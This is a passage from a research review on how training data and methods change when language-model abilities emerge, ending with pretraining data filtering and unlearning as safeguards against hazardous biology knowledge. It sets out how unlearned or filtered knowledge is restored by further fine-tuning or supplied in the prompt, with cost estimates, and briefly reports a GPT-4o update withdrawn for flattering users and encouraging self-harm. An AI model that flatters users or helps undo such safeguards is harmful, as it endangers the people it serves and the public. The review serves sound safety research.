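The mechanism that solves this task, called an induction head, also forms in real language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues (2022). In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. This supports the link between attention patterns and sudden abilities, but it does not show that repetition would have the same effect in a large model. Zucchet and colleagues also caution that most reports of emergence in large models plot ability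 against compute, which mixes the effects of longer training and greater size.

Factual recall also has a plateau. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies and tested it on new wordings about the same people. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall, then made no progress for a period nearly proportional to the number of people before it began to learn facts about individuals. When the researchers gave a fresh model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. This is good evidence that the delay comes from forming the attention patterns needed for recall rather than from storing the facts.

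Once formed, the recall mechanism works for everyone in the dataset, including rare individuals. Making some people appear much more often than others shortened the plateau but slowed the later learning of facts about the rest. The researchers avoided this trade-off by training on a subset of people first and then on everyone. The model learned more than it did with a fixed mixture, and the gains were largest when the dataset contained many people. The researchers speculate that similar plateaus occur for individual tasks within ordinary text, but have not tested this kind of schedule on a large model.

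The frequency of a hazardous fact therefore doesn't fully determine when a model learns it. A developer who leaves out hazardous facts still trains the recall mechanism on harmless ones, so someone who adds the hazardous ones later doesn't have to wait for the mechanism to form. But adding them may still be hard. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model on facts about new people, it learned little in the first few hundred steps and lost much of what it knew about the original people.

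### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of the training data produce this ability. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising labels.

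Some of the sequences were bursty, meaning that the character to be labeled had already appeared three times among the eight examples. In these sequences, the model could also find the right label by looking back at those appearances. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters the model had never seen and assigned them labels at random for each sequence.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, the model got better at learning from context and worse at remembering fixed labels. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, and so did giving each character several possible labels. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn to do this from the same data.

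In most of these experiments, the model either learned from context or memorised labels. It did both well when the frequencies of the characters followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, close to that of words in many languages. The model memorised the common characters and used context for unfamiliar ones, but it never memorised the rare ones. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) applies the same ideas to models that handle video and text, noting that video data also has bursts, skewed frequencies and changing meanings. The controlled evidence for each property still comes from the small transformer trained on handwritten characters.

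The variety of training data also has a threshold. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from up to 16 noisy examples. Each rule consisted of eight numbers, and the researchers varied how many different rules appeared in training. They compared each model with two ideal methods, one that assumes the rule is in the training set and one that works for any rule.

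With up to about 64 rules, the models closely matched the first method and did poorly on new rules. As the number of rules increased, they moved towards the second, more general method. More training examples of the same rules made a model more like the general method only above a threshold of between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). With fewer rules, more examples made it less like that method. The general ability could also be temporary. In a smaller model trained on too few rules, predictions first approached those of the general method and then moved away as training continued.

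The threshold roughly doubled when the rules had twice as many numbers. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Giving the smaller model more capacity raised the threshold, perhaps because the model could then memorise more rules before it had to generalise.

Adding data to speed up a wanted ability may therefore slow it down instead if the new data repeats a few tasks. In principle, narrow data could also keep a model from generalising to unwanted tasks. But Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. This means nobody can say whether a real training set falls above or below such a threshold for a particular ability.

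### Skills that wait for their parts

Some abilities combine simpler ones, and a model may perform the combination without having seen an example of it. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained the models on only some of the eight combinations, then asked them to generate the others.

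Combinations that differed from a training example in one property appeared before those that differed in two. The ability to produce these combinations emerged suddenly because it depended on the product of several simpler abilities. Producing new combinations took considerably more training when they included a property that was rare in the training data.

Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues defined success as the product of the three scores. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar effect with whole-answer accuracy. The order in which the combinations appeared is harder to explain by the scoring. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models, and compare their set-up to the use of mice or fruit flies in neuroscience.

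Evidence is mixed on whether composite mechanisms in language models form in stages or all at once. Kendiukhov describes heads that attend to the previous token as developing before the induction heads that build on them. But in Zucchet and colleagues' paired-token task, the two layers learned their parts at the same time, in a single jump. The parts of a composite skill may therefore not always appear early enough to signal that the skill is coming.

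When an ability combines several skills, this affects which data is worth adding or removing. Suppose an ability needs three skills, each of which takes a million relevant tokens to learn, and combining them takes no further practice. If the relevant tokens for these skills make up one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the training tokens, the model learns the skills after 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. It therefore gains the combined ability only after 100 billion tokens, when it has learned the third skill.

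With ten times as much data on the rarest component, the combined ability would form sooner, after 10 billion tokens, but the same increase for the most common component would make no difference. Removing 99 per cent of the data on the rarest component would delay the ability to 10 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore delay a combined ability by removing data on a single component, if that component is rare in the text that teaches wanted abilities. If every component is common in that text, the ability may still form even after the developer removes every document that describes the hazardous combination.

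## Training choices that bring wanted abilities forward

An ability tends to form sooner when more of the training data exercises it, so developers can bring a wanted ability forward by adding data on it. They can also choose when in training to add the data, what should come before and after it, and whether a stronger model should write it. Most experiments on these choices compare scores at a single compute budget and don't measure how far C_w fell. A higher score at equal compute implies that the model needed less compute to match the baseline, but it doesn't show how much less.

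### Reasoning data in pretraining

Developers usually teach models to reason after pretraining, by fine-tuning them on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting earlier helps. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One was trained on general text, including some mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20 per cent of the tokens. One of the three used a large, varied set (56 per cent mathematics, 17 per cent code, the rest science and general reasoning), another used a small set of 1.2 million carefully chosen long solutions, and the third used both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small set and applied reinforcement learning to two.

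| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each column uses different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model without early reasoning data raised its average to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three. The two final models scored about 14 and 40 per cent on two years of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition.

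Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. But their experiment does not separate the timing of the data from its amount. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples. Even when the fine-tuning set was doubled, its examples would have had to average about 21,000 tokens each to match the amount used in pretraining.

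Part of the final gap may also come from how well each model responded to post-training. On two sets of exam questions, the average score of the model without early reasoning data fell from 47 per cent after pretraining to 39 per cent after reinforcement learning. The model with both sets of reasoning data rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The test procedure changed between the two stages, but the drop suggests that the first model's later answers did not reflect all of its knowledge.

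The gains were also larger for particular abilities than for reasoning in general. Adding the varied set to pretraining raised average scores by 28 points in mathematics and 9 in code, but by less than one point on tests of common sense and reading. Because the set combined mathematics, code and science, the experiment can't show whether training on code helped with mathematics or vice versa.

Fine-tuning involved a clearer trade-off. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 59 per cent in mathematics and 44 per cent on following instructions after fine-tuning on the small set of long solutions, compared with 31 and 56 per cent after fine-tuning on both sets together. When the researchers doubled the amount of varied fine-tuning data for one model, its science score rose from 35 to 40 per cent, but its mathematics score fell from 28 to 23 per cent.

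### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

Mid-training lets developers add such data without repeating pretraining. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) began by applying the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to two open models of 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 improved substantially, while Llama-3.2 barely improved and tended to give a final answer immediately, then repeat itself until it reached the token limit.

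Mid-training Llama on twenty billion tokens from a good collection of mathematical web pages made it respond much better to reinforcement learning. A lower-quality mathematical collection made little difference. Replacing a tenth of the web pages with worked problems brought no further benefit when the solutions were short, but a large one when they were long and included checking and backtracking. However, the long solutions also made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Making instruction-following data 1 per cent of the mixture allowed the model to benefit from the short solutions, but did not prevent the drops with the long ones.

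Wang and colleagues report that Llama models given a larger mid-training run of 220 billion tokens matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning. All 14 benchmarks were mathematical. The extra training also took extra compute, so the result does not show that the models gained the ability with less total compute.

In both this work and the pretraining experiment, tests run before post-training missed some of the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that the gains from longer mid-training often appeared only after reinforcement learning. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, adding the small set to the varied one made no difference after pretraining but raised scores by 4 points after fine-tuning. A developer who compares recipes by testing only the pretrained models could therefore choose the wrong one.

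Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal compute. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. By their formula, reinforcement learning on one problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, takes as much compute as ordinary training on about 20,000 tokens.

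On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did best on the first attempt when 80 per cent of the budget went to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in training, they did better when most of the budget went to reinforcement learning. Combining the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on these harder problems. At least for very small models trained only on arithmetic problems, the best split depends on whether a developer wants a model to be reliable on familiar tasks or to solve harder ones.

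### A formal-language phase and distillation

Early training data need not be about the wanted ability. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) examines a short first phase of training on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. These strings share some of the hierarchical structure of natural language, so learning them might make ordinary text easier to learn. The researchers also run versions with random data or ordinary text in the first phase, to check that any benefit comes from the rules.

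They measure the benefit as a saving in tokens. Suppose 500 steps on a formal language allow a model to reach, after 6,000 steps on ordinary text, a loss that would otherwise take 10,000. The saving is:

1 − (6,000 + 500)/10,000 = 35 per cent

For large models, it matters whether the number of training steps saved grows with the length of training. In a hypothetical example, if the first phase saved a fixed 3,500 steps, that would be 35 per cent of a 10,000-step run but only 0.35 per cent of a million-step run. A lower average loss also doesn't show which abilities the model has learned sooner.

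Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, has a more direct effect on specific abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more mathematics problems than the original Qwen model, whether it had one attempt at each problem or many. Some of the gains in Akter and colleagues' experiment may also come from distillation, because the small set contained solutions by strong teacher models.

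Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a student model, not counting the compute used to train its teacher. Once a large model has an ability, distillation can quickly spread it to smaller models. It does less to make the ability first appear sooner, because the teacher must already be able to do the task.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, the earlier training phases determine when an ability appears, and developers could detect that ability before reinforcement learning by giving the model many attempts. If it creates abilities,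 post-training can lower C_w by itself.

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. A high pass@256 can therefore reveal an ability that would rarely show in a single attempt.

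Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could.

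Lucky guesses explain little of this result. The researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it solved in under 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods stay within the original model's abilities, but leave open whether much longer training would change that.

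Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt is probably high enough for pass@256 to be close to 100 per cent already. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on a few solutions. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems 20 times over, its first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth round and the last, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

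They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks, even though there were no correct answers to reward, so training could only make wrong ones less likely. This result is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues also found problems that later versions solved after the original model had failed all 256 attempts, but this is weaker evidence of a new ability because the later success could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time.

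Chance could also explain the gain in a study of tool use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that required one search to build on another. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it, gaining five questions and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the model gained three and lost three. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. A copy of the model that learned from expert examples on the same training questions solved only 73. It missed nine questions that the reinforcement-learning version solved, and solved one that the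 reinforcement-learning version missed.

Measurements inside models also conflict on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, while the model's internal signals of arithmetic errors stayed the same. Bangera and Gupta take this as support for the view that the ability was already there. However, their first snapshot came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they would have missed any earlier change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. These could reflect new abilities or a change in how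 the model writes its answers.

### Combining skills that a model already has

Experiments that control what a model learned before reinforcement learning resolve much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained their arithmetic models with reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. On problems in the pretraining range, this training improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. When they trained on problems slightly beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent on problems harder than those in pretraining. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard, because the model then rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

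The researchers also tested whether the models could apply their arithmetic in a new setting, such as a story about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to produce this transfer when the new setting made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining data or less. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in the new setting had only two.

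Other experiments disagree about how much preparation a model needs before it can combine skills:

- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills once fine-tuning had taught the separate skills. The result also held for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that separate skills were not enough. Reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included problems with two parts.
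- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately gave good results on each, but models usually failed on problems that required both.

The order in which models learn to combine skills may depend on how the combinations are structured. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. During reinforcement learning, models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between two shallow parts before those that required a long chain of dependent steps. They also learned to solve puzzles larger than those in training.

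Longer training seems to help most where the original model is weak. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the ProRL project found steady gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also links the expansion of abilities to unfamiliar domains, but describes the wider question as still under debate.

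Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with enough attempts the original model could produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. In practice, a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful mainly when a program can pick out the correct answer.

A model that becomes more reliable on single steps can also become able to complete longer tasks, just as small gains per token can produce a jump in fully correct answers. On a task of 50 steps with independent errors, raising per-step reliability from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower C_w for the whole task even if it only sharpened existing skills. The controlled experiments suggest that earlier training has to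 supply the component skills, while reinforcement learning can determine when a model combines them reliably. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the clearest results come from models with 100 million.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The combined effect of all such choices shows up in how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first placed models and benchmarks on a common scale:

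score = σ(s(A − D))

Here A is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Because A draws on a model's results across several benchmarks, a gain on one of them has less influence than it would on a single score. They then related capability to training compute, F:

A = k ln F + b

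The constant k describes how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b describes the quality of the training recipe, including its data. Better recipes raise b, so a model needs less compute to reach the same A. The compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) each year, where Δb is the yearly rise in b. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about six. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this estimate because their training compute doesn't reflect everything that went into them.

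The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three Llama families of four models each. The first two families give reductions of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no reduction) to 50. A separate calculation that follows the most efficient recipes, instead of the most capable models, gives ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Llama 3.1 alone gives thirtyfold on that measure. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures, which are well above earlier estimates, but found no strong reason to exclude them. They also assume that better recipes save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

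A single capability score can hide differences between abilities. Some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general score predicted and worse on a benchmark with images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. If the compute needed for general capability falls sixfold each year, the compute needed for a particular ability could therefore fall much faster or slower.

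One analysis found that the most capable models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, probably contributed, but the apparent change came several months before their rise. The method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none, so the date is weak evidence about the cause.

If better recipes help unwanted abilities as much as wanted ones, then with a sixfold yearly reduction, a hundredfold rise in C_u would delay unwanted abilities by about 1.4 years, compared with 2.2 years in the earlier example.

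## Leaving hazardous documents out of the training data

Better training recipes can bring unwanted abilities forward along with wanted ones, so developers also need methods that target only the unwanted ones. One such method is unlearning, which trains a finished model further to remove an ability. Unlearning takes little compute because it doesn't require repeating pretraining, and developers can first test the model to see which hazardous abilities it has. But a little more training usually brings the ability back. Some researchers have therefore turned to data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the ability doesn't form.

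### Why unlearned abilities return

A well-known unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. As *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes it, RMU pushes the activations for text on the forget domain, the subject a model should stay bad at, towards a random direction. It also preserves the activations for text on the retain domain, the subjects the model should stay good at. The training loss has two matching parts:

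loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, h₀ for those of the original model, and u for the random direction. The constant c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much weight preserving the rest gets.

Circuit breaking is similar. It adds small sets of trainable parameters at several layers and trains them to make the activations for hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of hazardous text without changing how it processes harmless text.

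Both methods change how a model processes hazardous text, but the knowledge may remain in its parameters. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for this, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies to RMU. The researchers first make a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrain it on 80 per cent of them and test it on the other 20 per cent. They divide the facts so that the two groups reveal as little as possible about each other. On three sets of facts, covering biology, computer security and the dates of historical events, accuracy was 27 to 33 per cent after unlearning and 50 to 64 per cent after retraining. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model probably still held them after unlearning.

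The knowledge can also return by accident. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites a finding by Doshi and Stickland (2024) that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restores it. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard without noticing.

Newer methods make unlearning last longer. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that reduced how much unlearned knowledge a 3-billion-parameter Llama model recovered, whether the later training used hazardous or harmless text. The addition slightly lowered retained knowledge and general performance. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer could consistently undo the methods that existed then. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns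 are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining.

Leaving hazardous documents out of the training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because users already had copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release.

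### The Deep Ignorance filter

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They chose biology, which raises some of the most serious concerns about misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

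O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy domain, a fairly harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one. They took it from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), which Li and colleagues (2024) introduced together with RMU. Experts wrote its multiple-choice biology questions to test knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

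The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for specialist terms. The researchers used a language model to extract candidate terms from the papers and then to check whether each was relevant, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This search takes little compute, and it cleared about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents.

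The second stage passes the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model trained to estimate how likely a text is to belong to the proxy domain. Its training set contained about 198,000 documents. The original papers were all scientific articles, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and popular articles to train the classifier to recognise the same knowledge in other forms.

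The keyword search caught 98 per cent of the test documents in the proxy domain. If it did as well on the whole training set, the relevant data would become 50 times rarer, and C_u would rise about fiftyfold by the simple frequency arithmetic for a model of fixed size. The real increase is probably smaller, because the test documents resembled those used to build the keyword list. The filter was also built for English text, so there is little assurance that it works in other languages.

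Between 42 and 56 per cent of the test documents that the keyword search flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. The proportion is probably higher in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer. The researchers accepted these false alarms to avoid missing relevant documents. One way to lose less harmless text is to filter single tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

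Filtering took little compute. The version that used the most applied both stages to all the data and took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of the filtering compute went to generating text to train the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The compute needed to run the classifier grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model being trained, so its share of the total should fall for larger models.

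Filtering took more machine time than the FLOP count suggests. A full filtering run used 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The FLOP count also omits the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion for mid-training on a mixture rich in scientific papers and instructions. Training each model took about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. They repeated a little of the data for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

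The "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42 per cent of those in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in mid-training. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, and so removed 4.96 per cent.

Models can guess the answers to many of the WMDP biology questions, so their scores can overstate what they have learned. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46 per cent. Three other language models scored 50 to 55 per cent when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868.

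They also made a version in which the model is never shown the options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question, adjusting for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without a list, such as those with the option "all of the above". Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

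| Score (per cent) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy questions, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but it kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may come from using the options to guess, since the researchers kept questions that one or two of the three models could answer from the options alone. But the version with hidden options is less sensitive and could miss a small amount of remaining knowledge, since even the unfiltered model beat chance on it by only 11 points.

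The filter appears to work much better once the test is corrected. The filtered models still scored 49 and 57 per cent on the 405 guessable questions. The strongly filtered model scored 40 per cent on the uncorrected test, which suggests much more remaining knowledge than its score on the version with hidden options.

A low score can also mean a model is unfamiliar with the test format, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their keyword search flagged. Both models gained about two points on the proxy questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. This is evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

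Filtering did little visible harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real benefit, because nearly all of the gain comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers report two scores for the unfiltered model on that test, 47 and 52 per cent, so the measurement is too noisy to show an improvement. They also acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

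The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods about the proxy domain. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed these into the mid-training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

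### How much further training the models withstood

Without further training, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better when the options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions didn't change.

The researchers then trained the models on the proxy papers. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected with the best post-pretraining methods. This fits the idea that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

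In absolute terms, though, the safeguard is modest. The further training used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original run. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They also warn that a better attack might succeed sooner, since tests of this kind can show only that particular attempts failed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, use the processor time that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. From the same training runs, Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the amount that could be needed to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues treat it as an amount that the models withstood. If O'Brien and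 colleagues' interpretation is right, full recovery would cost more, though probably still very little by the standards of AI development.

The estimate also assumes that suitable data is available and that someone has the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think data could be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. They add that nobody yet knows how the effort put into such a collection affects the result. The obstacle would be small for knowledge that is already public, so filtering protects best when the removed information is hard to find elsewhere.

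### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt, because they had still learned to read from the rest of their training data even though the hazardous facts had been removed.

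This is a serious limit for models that search the web, because a search tool can supply what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harm may be limited, since a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is more reassuring for single facts than for tasks where the difficulty lies in combining many sources, which the experiment did not test.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the answer, as a model with this safeguard still had trouble answering. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the broadest protection of any combination tested. However, none of the models withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

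The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher could then get help with questions that the model could not answer for anyone else.

WMDP also tests factual knowledge rather than the full ability to cause harm, which may require skills such as planning, using tools and interpreting images. The results therefore provide little evidence about hazardous skills that a model could develop from harmless text. They also do not extend to unwanted behaviour such as producing toxic text, where filtering has been less effective.

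### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own test, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

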